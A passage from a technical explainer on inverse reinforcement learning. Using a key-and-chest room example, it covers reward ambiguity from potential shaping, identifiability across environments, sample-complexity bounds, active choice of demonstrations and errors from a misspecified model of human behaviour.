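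The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards consistent with the observed policy. It is larger still for an agent that always takes the best action, because its behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. Suppose the reward is w for each step with the key in hand plus 1 for each step with the chest open, and the agent can't put the key down. With γ = 0.9, taking the key and opening the chest is worth 9w + 8.1, and never taking the key is worth 0. An optimal agent that starts without the key therefore behaves identically for every w above −0.9, so its behaviour doesn't reveal whether w is positive, negative or zero.

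### Potential shaping: paying for the key

A soft-optimal agent gives away more, but not enough to settle what the key is worth. Take a simplified room in which the agent has two options at each step. Without the key, it can pick up the key or wait. With the key, it can open the chest or wait. Once the chest is open, it can look around or wait, and neither changes anything. With γ at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, all three of the following rewards produce the same probabilities:

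| Situation | Action | Probability | True reward | Reward with key bonus | Reward with V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key, chest shut | pick up key | 0.76 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.28 |
| No key, chest shut | wait | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | −1.42 |
| Key, chest shut | open chest | 0.79 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.24 |
| Key, chest shut | wait | 0.21 | 0 | −0.1 | −1.55 |
| Key, chest open | look around | 0.50 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.69 |
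| Key, chest open | wait | 0.50 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.69 |

The key bonus is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Here Φ is 1 when the agent has the key and 0 otherwise. The agent gains 0.9 for picking up the key and then loses 0.1 on every later step. After discounting, these losses total 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, which cancels the gain. If the agent could drop the key, it would lose 1 when it did, and the discounted sum would again be zero.

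Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every MDP. For soft-optimal agents with rewards that depend on the state and action, shaping is also the only source of ambiguity. If two rewards explain the same policy with value functions V₁ and V₂, they differ by a shaping term with potential V₁ − V₂.

In the key-bonus column, the reward is positive for picking up the key and slightly negative for holding it. Multiplying the potential by −10 reverses both signs, giving −9 for picking up the key and 1 for each step of holding it, as much as for the open chest. The behaviour is the same under both rewards, so it cannot show whether the agent likes or dislikes picking up or holding keys, or how strongly.

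The last column sets V to zero everywhere, so the reward is just the logarithm of each action's probability. Picking up the key now earns more than a step with the chest open (−0.28 against −0.69). No state is worth more than any other, so under this reward the agent takes every step towards the chest for its own sake, rather than as a means to an end. The reward still predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly.

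The ambiguity grows if the reward may also depend on the next state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that a soft-optimal policy then determines the reward up to potential shaping and a further change called S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If the agent fumbles the key half the time, a reward of 2 for a successful grab and 0 for a fumble produces the same behaviour as a reward of 1 for either. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value. The same ambiguity remains for the agent assumed in Bayesian IRL, which may make a mistake now but expects to make none later.

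### Why behaviour responds to so many variables

The policy does determine the gap between the values of two actions in the same state, which is β log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)). In the table, picking up the key is worth about 1.1 more than waiting. Part of a gap may come from immediate reward and part from what the action leads to. Cao and colleagues call separating the two the fundamental challenge of IRL.

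The second part can involve many variables even when the reward has one input because, as Koller and Parr warned, value also depends on variables that affect the reward indirectly. Suppose the reward depends only on the chest, and each variable's next value depends on itself and two others. One step ahead, the expected reward can depend on three variables, two steps ahead on seven, three steps ahead on fifteen, and four steps ahead on all twenty.

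These dependencies also create interactions in the agent's behaviour. Suppose a bolt also holds the chest shut, whether or not the agent has the key. An agent that can't remove the bolt has no reason to fetch the key while the bolt is in place. Its behaviour therefore depends on the combination of bolt and key, although its reward depends on neither. A flexible reward model trained on this behaviour could easily learn an interaction between them.

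### What this means for reading a learned reward

If the reward can be any function of state and action, the fact that it depends on a variable is not evidence that the agent cares about that variable. For example, choosing a V that depends on the lamp makes the reward depend on the lamp without changing the behaviour.

Behaviour also does not determine the shape of the relationship between a variable and the reward. When a driver holds a steady speed, shaping with a potential Φ that depends on speed adds −(1 − γ)Φ(speed) to the reward at each step. Since Φ can be any function, the reward for holding a steady speed can vary with speed in any way, as long as the rewards for speeding up and slowing down are adjusted to match. Potentials that depend on two variables can similarly add or remove interactions between them.

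Behaviour can still support some conclusions about the reward. In the simplified room, no choice of V removes the chest from the reward. Without a reward for the chest, an agent that already held the key would prefer opening it to waiting only if it enjoyed the movement itself, and its indifference once the chest is open rules that out. More generally, shaping changes the return of a T-step run by γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), so it changes the returns of two runs by the same amount if they have the same length and the same first and last states. When outcomes are certain, the difference between their returns is therefore a reliable fact about the agent, unlike the reward for a single step.

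How much this ambiguity matters depends on why we want to learn the reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that we need an agent's true motives to understand its preferences, but not to imitate it.

The ambiguity also matters for transfer. If the key bonus is multiplied by 20, picking up the key gives a reward of 18 and each later step with it gives −2. At γ = 0.9 the agent behaves as before. But a planner with γ = 0.95 given the same reward never picks up the key, because the bonus and later penalties add up to −20 after discounting, while the chest is worth only 18.05. Under the true reward, the planner would go straight to the key.

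Changing the dynamics can be just as harmful. In the original room, the chest never opens while the key is still on the floor. If the reward may depend on the next state, the data don't constrain the reward for that transition. If a push-button replaces the lock, that transition becomes the one that matters most. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models of behaviour can't guarantee transfer to different dynamics or a different discount factor, however small the change. In both cases, the feasible set contains rewards that are as far apart as their measure of distance allows. For changed dynamics, the proof relies on letting the reward vary with the next state, so the result doesn't directly apply to rewards that don't.

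### When restricting the reward removes the ambiguity

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state rules out most shaping terms, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) usually varies with the action. In the table, picking up the key earned 0.9 and waiting earned 0, a difference that no reward based on the state alone can reproduce.

Cao and colleagues show that an observer of a soft-optimal agent can identify a state-only reward, up to a constant, if and only if no function of the state other than a constant has the same expected next value under every action. When each action has a certain outcome, this condition holds exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can choose between them from a single state, which may be one of the two. The simplified room meets the condition. Without the key, the agent can choose between having it and not having it. With the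 key, it can choose between an open chest and a shut one. An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the state can therefore conclude that the key has no reward of its own.

The condition fails for anything the agent can't influence, such as the daylight in the Bayesian example, even if the reward is limited to a single weight on daylight. But if the current light helps predict the light at the next step, the agent's choices can still reveal whether it values other things, such as an open chest, more by day.

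Restricting the reward to a short list of features works on the same principle. Two sets of weights explain the same soft-optimal policy exactly when their rewards differ by a shaping term, so the weights are ambiguous only if the features can be combined into a shaping term. "Key in hand" and "chest open" can't be combined this way. Adding a third feature, "picks up the key", brings the ambiguity back, because weights of 0.9 on picking up the key and −0.1 on holding it give exactly the key bonus.

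A restriction must also be correct, or the observer may infer the wrong reward. Suppose a designer rewarded the agent according to the key-bonus column. An observer who assumed a state-only reward would find one that fits the behaviour perfectly, and would wrongly conclude that the key brings no reward. The assumption is partly testable, since most policies cannot be explained by any state-only reward, but the test would not detect the error in this case.

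### Choosing one reward, keeping them all or averaging

Most algorithms choose one reward from the feasible set by a rule, such as the largest margin over other policies or the highest prior probability. This is enough for imitation in the original environment, because any reward that fully explains the policy will reproduce it there. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls these methods "best-case" because they are guaranteed to succeed in a new environment only if the chosen reward is the true one.

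Another response is to keep the whole feasible set. An observer can then either report only what is true of every reward in the set or choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across it. This avoids choosing one reward arbitrarily, but estimating the set takes a lot of data. Lazzati and Metelli object that the worst-case policy can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. Worst-case planning also requires an artificial limit on the size of the rewards, since otherwise the worst-case loss is infinite.

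They prefer to average the rewards in the feasible set, and they call the result the centroid. They show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely favours some policies over others before any behaviour has been seen. They instead limit the value function and the advantages of actions, so that every policy under consideration corresponds to an equally large set of rewards. For a soft-optimal agent, the centroid is then log π(a|s), up to scale, because V is as likely to be positive as negative and the terms containing it in the formula for r average to zero. For an agent that always acts optimally, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the action the agent took in each visited state and 0 to any other.

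Computing a centroid requires no planning and no knowledge of the dynamics. Lazzati and Metelli tested the idea on small grids in which the effects of the arrow actions had been reversed. Planning with the centroid produced policies that replayed the expert's actions as far as possible. That is a reasonable aim for someone who has to act without further information, but the centroid is about the worst available account of what the agent wants, because it is the V = 0 column of the table. A planner that used the optimal-agent version of the centroid in the push-button room would still pick up the key.

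### Learning from different dynamics

The ambiguity comes from V, so an observer could try to find out V from a second source. Suppose two agents have the same reward but live under different dynamics or have different discount factors. The formula for r applies to both, so for every state and action

β log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = β log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

These are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of the states for each agent. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so the reward can at best be determined up to a constant. Cao and colleagues showed that two sufficiently different environments achieve this. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank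 2n − 1, which a computer can check.

Two environments with the same discount factor are "sufficiently different" only if every variable moves differently in them. If a variable moves the same way in both, the observer can't rule out some shaping term in that variable. For example, comparing two rooms that differ only in the lock on the chest doesn't reveal whether the agent values the key. The key passes from the floor to the agent's hand in the same way in both rooms, so the key bonus cancels out in both. The observer has to change what happens to the key itself. If the key kept slipping from the agent's hand, an agent with the key bonus could collect 0.9 repeatedly, and would behave differently from one that cared only about the chest.

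Changing the discount factor affects all the variables at once. Rolland and colleagues show that two agents with different discount factors in the same environment reveal the reward under the same condition that makes a state-only reward identifiable from one agent. The simplified room meets this condition. The second discount factor helps because the enlarged key bonus no longer cancels out for a more patient agent, as the planner with γ = 0.95 shows.

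The theorem also assumes that both agents have exactly the same reward and that the observer knows their temperatures and their policies in every state. Small errors can matter a lot if the equations nearly have extra solutions, so Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test for estimated dynamics, which requires a margin proportional to the estimation error. The size of the matrix is another obstacle. For the twenty-variable room with four actions, it would have about 4.2 million rows and 2.1 million columns, whereas their experiments had at most 400 states.

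In those experiments, all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states passed the check. A 100-cell grid in which the agent's moves went wrong at two different rates also passed, and the method recovered the reward up to a constant. But Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of agents is not enough to identify an unrestricted reward if some variable changes independently of the agent's actions and the other variables. This rules out many real problems, since weather and market prices are typical examples of such variables.

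Rolland and colleagues illustrate the problem, and a way round it, with a model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and its productivity, which varies randomly. Two environments with different amounts of random variation gave a matrix of rank 552, well below the 799 required. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment made it possible to identify the weights exactly, as 1, 1 and −1. This worked even though the firm can't influence its productivity, because none of the three features depends on productivity alone. The restriction rules out in advance any reward for high productivity in itself, which is the only thing the behaviour could not have revealed.

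It is sometimes possible to predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition, which tests whether every reward that fits the observed environments leads to the same policy in a particular new one. On a windy grid, four agents in different wind conditions were enough to predict behaviour under new wind conditions, although the reward remained ambiguous. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result that transfer from a single environment has no general guarantee, because here the observer has several environments and can check the new one in advance.

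A person's comparisons between runs also provide information about the reward, but how much depends on which runs are compared. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of complete runs from the usual starting states still leave potential shaping undetermined. Comparisons of short fragments can remove this ambiguity, because a fragment may begin anywhere, including with the key already in hand. If the person's errors follow an assumed formula exactly, unlimited comparisons of fragments determine the reward for every possible transition.

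### Learning from agents of known suboptimality

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use several imperfect agents instead of several environments. The observer states an upper limit on how far each agent's return falls below the best possible. A reward stays in the feasible set only if every agent is within its limit under that reward. Adding an agent never enlarges the set, and is sure to shrink it if the agent spends enough time on new states or actions and has a low enough limit.

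The earlier example with an unknown weight w on the key shows why poor performance can be informative. Watching an optimal agent showed only that w is above −0.9. Suppose the observer also watches an agent that never takes the key, and knows that it loses at most 8.1 by doing so. Its loss is 9w + 8.1, so w can't be positive. The optimal agent's behaviour alone could not show this, because it doesn't reveal how much worse the alternatives are.

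Kim and colleagues prove that agents who are all far from optimal can be enough to learn the reward from, as long as together they cover the right parts of the environment. They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each agent knew about only one portal. They scored the truly optimal policy under the learned reward and measured how far it fell short of the best possible score. As the number of agents rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats whatever the agents do often as desirable.

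The method depends on knowing the limits, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them by trial and error when they are unknown. It also can't determine whether an agent values something as a means or as an end. Potential shaping changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gaps between good and bad agents. Apart from the effect of fixing a scale for the rewards, information about those gaps can't distinguish an agent that wants the key from one that wants only what is in the chest.

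## How many demonstrations are needed

Even unlimited data on an agent's behaviour does not fully determine the reward. Using only ten demonstrations adds sampling error, because another ten runs of the same agent would differ somewhat and lead to different weights. Theorists study this with sample-complexity bounds, which give the number of observations an algorithm needs to bring its error below some level ε with high probability.

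The number of demonstrations needed depends heavily on what the observer wants to learn. To imitate the agent, the observer only needs a policy that achieves about as much reward as the agent does. To explain the agent, the observer needs the reward weights. A more cautious observer may want the feasible reward set, which contains every reward compatible with the behaviour. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) point out in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that finding just one compatible reward takes no demonstrations, because a reward of zero everywhere always qualifies.

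### Imitating the agent

With a linear reward, an observer who knows the agent's feature totals knows its return under any weights. Suppose each run in the room with the locked chest lasts 50 steps, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Each of the twenty variables then has a total between 0 and 50. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from the true mean, gives a number of demonstrations that puts all twenty estimated totals within ε of the truth with 95% probability:

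n = 50² × log(2 × 20 / 0.05) / (2ε²)

For ε = 5, a tenth of the maximum, n is 335. The observer then knows the agent's return to within 5 under every reward whose weights have absolute values summing to 1 or less. Adding the 190 pairs of variables as features raises n only to 452, because n grows with the logarithm of the number of features. With ten demonstrations, the error is only guaranteed to be at most 29, which is useless. However, the inequality allows for the most variable behaviour possible, and the observer needs far fewer demonstrations if the agent does nearly the same thing in every run.

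Learning a reward is not obviously a better way to imitate than behaviour cloning, which learns the policy directly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare their bounds for IRL with those that Foster and colleagues (2024) proved for behaviour cloning. When outcomes are certain and the model is correct, both bounds on the error in the predicted runs are proportional to d/n. For IRL, d is the number of features in the reward, and for cloning it is the number in a simple formula for the policy. IRL is therefore preferable when the reward needs fewer features than the policy. The room is an example, because one weight describes the reward, while a formula for the policy has to express that the key is worth fetching only when the chest is shut.

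### Recovering every compatible reward

In small MDPs, an observer can estimate the whole feasible set. Zhao and colleagues give algorithms whose sample requirements are polynomial in the number of states, and conclude that in this sense IRL is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. But for an MDP with 2²⁰ states, a polynomial sample requirement can still be impractically large.

Reinforcement learning theorists often handle large state spaces by assuming a linear MDP, where the reward and the probability of each next state are both weighted sums of d known features of the state and action. The number of samples an agent needs to learn to act well then depends on d, not on the number of states. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that learning the feasible set in a linear MDP still takes a number of expert samples proportional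 to the number of states, even if the expert never acts randomly and the observer can ask what the expert would do in any state.

Their proof uses a problem in which each run lasts one step and the agent can press a button or wait. The only feature is 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting, so the reward function has one unknown, θ, the reward for pressing, which must lie between −1 and 1.

- If the agent presses in every state, its behaviour is optimal for every θ from 0 to 1.
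- If it presses in every state but one, and waits in that one, only θ = 0 makes its behaviour optimal. Pressing requires θ to be at least 0, and waiting requires it to be at most 0.

One exception thus reduces the feasible set from a range of rewards to a single reward. To rule out an exception, the observer has to check every state, which takes 1,048,576 questions in the room.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, extend the result to imperfect experts whose shortfall lies in a known range, and to several weaker assumptions about the environment. Assuming that similar states have similar features doesn't help, because the agent might still act differently in them. Assuming that the agent's chosen actions have similar features in similar states does help, since the observer can then sample a spread of states and estimate the rest from those. If the observer already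 knows the policy, the bound no longer depends on the number of states, so the difficulty lies in learning exactly what the agent does in every state.

This lower bound seems mainly to show that the target is a poor one, since few people would want their account of an agent to change completely because the agent did something odd in one state out of a million.

### Scoring rewards instead of listing them

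Lazzati and colleagues propose scoring each reward instead of testing only whether it is in the feasible set. The score, called non-compatibility, is the best possible return under the reward minus the agent's return under it. Rewards in the feasible set score 0. In the button problem, if θ is 1 and the agent waits in one state out of 1,048,576, the score is about 0.000001, so the exception hardly matters.

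Their example is a person who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. The true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A reward that rates the cake slightly above the muffin scores 0.01, whereas one that rates the soup highest scores 2. The feasible set excludes both rewards without distinguishing between them. However, the score can miss large errors. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, although it has the wrong sign for both the cake and the soup.

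Their algorithm, CATY-IRL (from "compatibility for IRL"), applies the score as follows:

1. Explore the environment to learn its dynamics, without using the demonstrations.
2. Take a candidate reward and estimate the agent's return under it from the demonstrations.
3. Estimate the best possible return under that reward from the exploration data.
4. Accept the reward if the gap is at most a chosen threshold.

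Suppose that in each 50-step run the agent takes the key at once, opens the chest on the next step, keeps the key and never lights the lamp. With perfect estimates and a threshold of 5, the algorithm would reach these verdicts:

| Candidate reward, per step | Agent's return | Best possible | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the chest is open | 48 | 48 | 0 | accept |
| 1 if the key is in hand | 49 | 49 | 0 | accept |
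| 1 if the lamp is lit | 0 | 49 | 49 | reject |
| 0 always | 0 | 0 | 0 | accept |

The algorithm can therefore rule out a wrong account of the agent but can't confirm a right one. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that their framework shares this limitation with the feasible set.

The method needs two kinds of samples: demonstrations, which take up the expert's time, and exploration episodes, which the learner runs itself, perhaps in a simulator. Below, H is the number of steps in a run, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The bounds leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the allowed probability of failure.

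| Environment | Expert demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No structure | H³SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
| No structure, but a linear reward | H³d/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
| Linear MDP | H³d/ε² | H⁵d²/ε² |

If the reward is linear, the bound in the demonstrations column doesn't depend on the number of states. The room belongs in the middle row because its dynamics multiply the probabilities for separate variables, and a weighted sum of twenty features generally can't reproduce such a product. With four actions and ε = 5, the exploration bound is about 2 × 10¹⁶ episodes, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in an environment without structure. An observer who knows which variables influence which should need far less exploration, and one who already knows the dynamics needs none. Lazzati and colleagues didn't test the algorithm experimentally.

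### Estimating the weights

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the most encouraging result for recovering the weights. They prove that, for a soft-optimal agent and a linear reward with known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The result holds for both finite and continuous state spaces. Unlike an earlier guarantee for the weights, it doesn't require the demonstrations to cover all the states, which matters in the room because ten runs miss nearly all of them.

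The theorem measures squared error in units of curvature, which is how sharply the fitting loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. If outcomes are certain, the curvature for a feature is the variance of its total from run to run, divided by the agent's temperature. Suppose that in each run the agent makes one choice, whether to switch on a lamp, and its temperature is 1. The precision of the estimated weight then depends on how predictable the choice is:

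| True weight on the lamp | Probability of switching it on | Curvature | Standard error after 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 2.0 |

In every row, the curvature times the squared standard error is 0.01, or 1/n. With d features, the corresponding total is d/n at temperature 1. The guarantee is the same for every agent in these units, but the weights of a very consistent agent are much harder to measure. In the last row, the standard error understates the difficulty, because there is a 78% chance that the agent switches on the lamp in all 100 runs, and the best-fitting weight is then as large as the observer allows. The theorem therefore requires a minimum number of demonstrations, which rises as the curvature falls.

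Excess risk is how much worse the fitted reward does on the fitting loss than the best reward of the same form. Earlier work proved a bound on it that falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improve this to 1/n, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes about ten times as many demonstrations instead of 100 times. They also prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate, even if the observer already knows roughly what the weights are. The error in a weight falls only as 1/√n, so halving it still takes four times the data. When chance affects outcomes, it adds noise to the feature totals, and it is unknown whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible precision.

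Curvature also depends on how features vary together. Suppose the totals for "key in hand" and "chest open" each have a variance of 1 across runs and a correlation of 0.98, because the agent nearly always does one just before the other. After 100 demonstrations, the standard error is 0.1 for the sum of the two weights but 1.0 for their difference, so the observer knows quite precisely how much the agent values having both but has little evidence about which one it values. The key's weight has a standard error of 0.5, and reducing that to 0.1 would take about 2,500 demonstrations.

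### Weights that more data never settles

The 1/n rate doesn't apply to combinations of weights with no curvature, such as the weight on daylight. These combinations can't be learned from any number of demonstrations.

Sampling noise can push such weights far from zero. Suppose daylight varies at random and the ten recorded runs were sunnier than average. A maximum entropy method then raises the weight on daylight to close the gap between the total daylight in the recorded runs and the total its model predicts. This doesn't change the model's daylight, so the gap never closes and the weight grows until it reaches the limit the observer has set. After ten gloomy runs, the weight would grow just as far in the negative direction, so the weather during the recorded runs determines its sign.

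*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) prevents this drift by calculating the flat combinations from the dynamics beforehand and removing them from the loss. A pure likelihood method wouldn't cause the drift, because it scores only the agent's actions, but it would leave the weight on daylight at its starting value.

### Choosing the environment

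Repeating the same demonstration is an inefficient way to distinguish a reward for the key from a reward for the chest. Demonstrations in a room where the key keeps slipping from the agent's hand would distinguish them sooner. Villin and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea for cases where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain. For instance, a robotics laboratory can easily alter an object's weight or friction, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

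The observer picks the dynamics for each round of demonstrations from a fixed list. In a warm-up phase, it cycles through the list until its estimate of the weights is reasonably reliable. In the active phase, it picks the dynamics that would add the most information relative to what it already has. Suppose the observer has accumulated curvature of 50 for the chest and 0.5 for the key. The ordinary room would add 1 for the chest and nothing for the key, so its largest relative gain is 1/50 = 0.02. The room with the slippery key would add 0.2 for the chest and 0.4 for the key, so its largest relative gain is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the observer picks this room.

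After the warm-up, an agent planning with the learned reward falls short of the best return by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n, even under the least favourable dynamics on the list. The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate. For dynamics that aren't on the list, any weights that none of the listed dynamics reveal add an error that more demonstrations can't reduce. The theorem assumes known features and a known temperature. If the assumed temperature is wrong, the error grows with the resulting mismatch.

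Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated MDPs with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, they used each learned reward or policy under 1,000 new dynamics and recorded the worst shortfall, shown here multiplied by 100:

| Method | Dynamics all about equally different | Dynamics unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
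| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL under one fixed dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the gain in the first column comes from using several dynamics instead of one. Actively choosing among them helps noticeably only when some dynamics on the list are much more informative than others. When all the dynamics carried the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well.

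The largest saving came from a set of 100 mazes with 49 states each, in which the agent was rewarded for reaching and staying at one of three goals. Active choice without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling did after 100, but the theorem doesn't cover this version. The version with a warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with it. The warm-up length the theorem requires depends on the unknown weights, so Villin and colleagues can't calculate it. They used a third of the budget instead, which was apparently too long.

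The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. There the agent wanders at random, so the observer can infer that it has no preference among the squares it can reach. Successful demonstrations rarely provide such direct evidence of what does not affect the reward.

### Choosing where a demonstration starts

Often the observer can't change the dynamics but can choose the starting state. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose it using a probability distribution over rewards. Their method, PAC-EIG, selects the starting state whose demonstration is expected to give the most information about where the current policy makes serious mistakes. The aim is a "probably approximately correct" policy, whose return is less than ε below the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ.

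As long as no policy meets the standard, the current policy has a real chance of being badly wrong in some state, and watching the agent there yields at least a certain amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the process is guaranteed to end. The resulting bound on the expected number of queries grows with the square of the number of states and exceeds 200 million for a grid of 100 squares with four actions, so it is little help in predicting how long the method takes. In tests on such a grid, with two possible starting squares, a version that concentrates on frequently visited states met the standard for ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 queries.

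An earlier method, which asks for demonstrations where the agent's actions are hardest to predict, can get stuck. In one test grid, it kept querying a "jail" square that the agent can't leave. All actions there are equally good, so the agent chooses randomly however well the observer understands it. On the same grid, PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials. It helped that only three reward values were unknown.

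PAC-EIG's guarantee covers the policy but not the reward, because an observer can imitate an expert by knowing which action is better without knowing by how much. For people who want to understand an animal's or a driver's motives, Bajgar and colleagues offer a second rule, Reward-EIG. It chooses demonstrations to reduce uncertainty about the reward itself, but has no comparable guarantee. The two rules performed similarly when runs could start anywhere, but their results differed on the grid with two starting squares.

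### Twenty variables and ten demonstrations

To apply the 1/n result to the room, suppose that outcomes are certain, the temperature is 1 and the twenty feature totals are uncorrelated. The precision of each weight then depends only on its curvature and the number of demonstrations:

| Curvature per demonstration | Standard error after 10 | Standard error after 100 | Demonstrations for a standard error of 0.25 |
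|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1,600 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit | never enough |

The number of states doesn't appear in this calculation, so a large state space doesn't by itself make the problem hopeless. Ten demonstrations could reveal a strong preference about something the agent varies freely from run to run, but almost nothing about a variable it nearly always treats the same way. The calculation also relies on large-sample approximations, which may not hold for only ten runs.

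A readable account of the reward also has to leave out irrelevant variables. Suppose the observer lists every variable whose estimated weight is more than two standard errors from zero. Each irrelevant variable then has about a 5% chance of being listed. With nineteen irrelevant variables and independent errors, there is a 59% chance that at least one is listed. Requiring three standard errors lowers that chance to 5%, but detecting a weight of a given size then takes 2.25 times as many demonstrations. If the candidates also include all pairs of variables, the chance of listing at least one irrelevant candidate rises to 43%, even at three standard errors.

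### When the features must be found too

The favourable bounds all assume that the observer is given the right features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem still applies if the features are wrong, but the weights then converge to the best fit those features allow. Suppose an agent can choose freely whether to have a chest open and whether to have a lamp lit, and gets a reward of 2 for doing both and 0 otherwise. At temperature 1, it chooses both 71% of the time and each other combination 10% of the time. An observer whose only features are "chest open" and "lamp lit" will find a weight of 1.43 on each. More data will make the observer increasingly sure that the agent values an open chest with the lamp unlit, which earns it no reward. The observer could detect the error by checking the fit's predictions, because it predicts that the agent will choose the chest alone 16% of the time instead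 of 10%.

Adding a feature for every pair of variables would fix this example, but it would also increase the number of weights from 20 to 210, which would make the total squared error in the theorem about ten times larger. The new features would overlap heavily with the old ones, lowering the curvature further.

If the reward depends on only a few features from a long list, finding them need not take so many demonstrations. In ordinary regression, the number of observations needed to pick k relevant features out of p grows roughly as k log p, provided the features aren't too strongly correlated. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem doesn't cover this kind of selection, so it doesn't show that the same rate holds in IRL. Correlated features, such as the key and the chest, also make the selection harder.

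Some results cover rewards without fixed features, but they have weaker guarantees. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows very general families of policies. Its error bounds depend on the covering number, which is the number of policies needed to have one close to every policy in the family. The method converges to a "least-squares" reward, which is selected by a mathematical convention from all the rewards that fit and may differ from the agent's own. According to *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a maximum-likelihood method by Zeng and colleagues (2022) needs about 1/ε² demonstrations when the reward is a smooth nonlinear function, and is guaranteed to reach only a stationary point.

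Villin and colleagues suggest training a neural network and treating its last hidden layer as the features, but leave this to future work. The formulas for fixed features would then give a standard error for each feature's weight. If the observer trained the network on the same few demonstrations, those standard errors would omit the uncertainty about the features, which could easily be the larger part of the total.

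## Errors in the assumed model of the person or the environment

To infer a reward from an agent's actions, an IRL method needs a rule for how the agent chooses actions given a reward. Most methods assume that the agent always takes the best action, that it makes occasional mistakes but plans as if it will make none later, or that it is soft-optimal. Skalse and Abate call such a rule a behavioural model and point out that people violate all three. For example, people tend to discount the future so that their preferences change as a reward gets closer, and they often avoid risks that an optimal agent would take. Even with a correct rule, the reward remains ambiguous. Misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed rule or environment and the real one, adds errors that more data may not remove.

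*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student plans well has to attribute the late nights and the missed deadline to the student's preferences.

### Procrastination

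In a simulated example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. Each day she can work, for a reward of −1, or wait, for a reward of 0. If she works, she later receives a further reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with the delay. She waits for eight days and works on the ninth, and an observer tries to infer R.

An optimal agent does the task on the first day or not at all, because a task worth doing is worth slightly more today than tomorrow. An observer who assumes that Alice is optimal apart from random mistakes therefore treats each day of waiting as evidence that she doesn't care about the task. In the simulation, after six days of waiting, this observer was very confident that R was smaller than the cost of working. When Alice finally worked, the estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the best remaining explanation was that her choices were mostly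 random.

A second analysis allowed for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. It estimated R and k together, and never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

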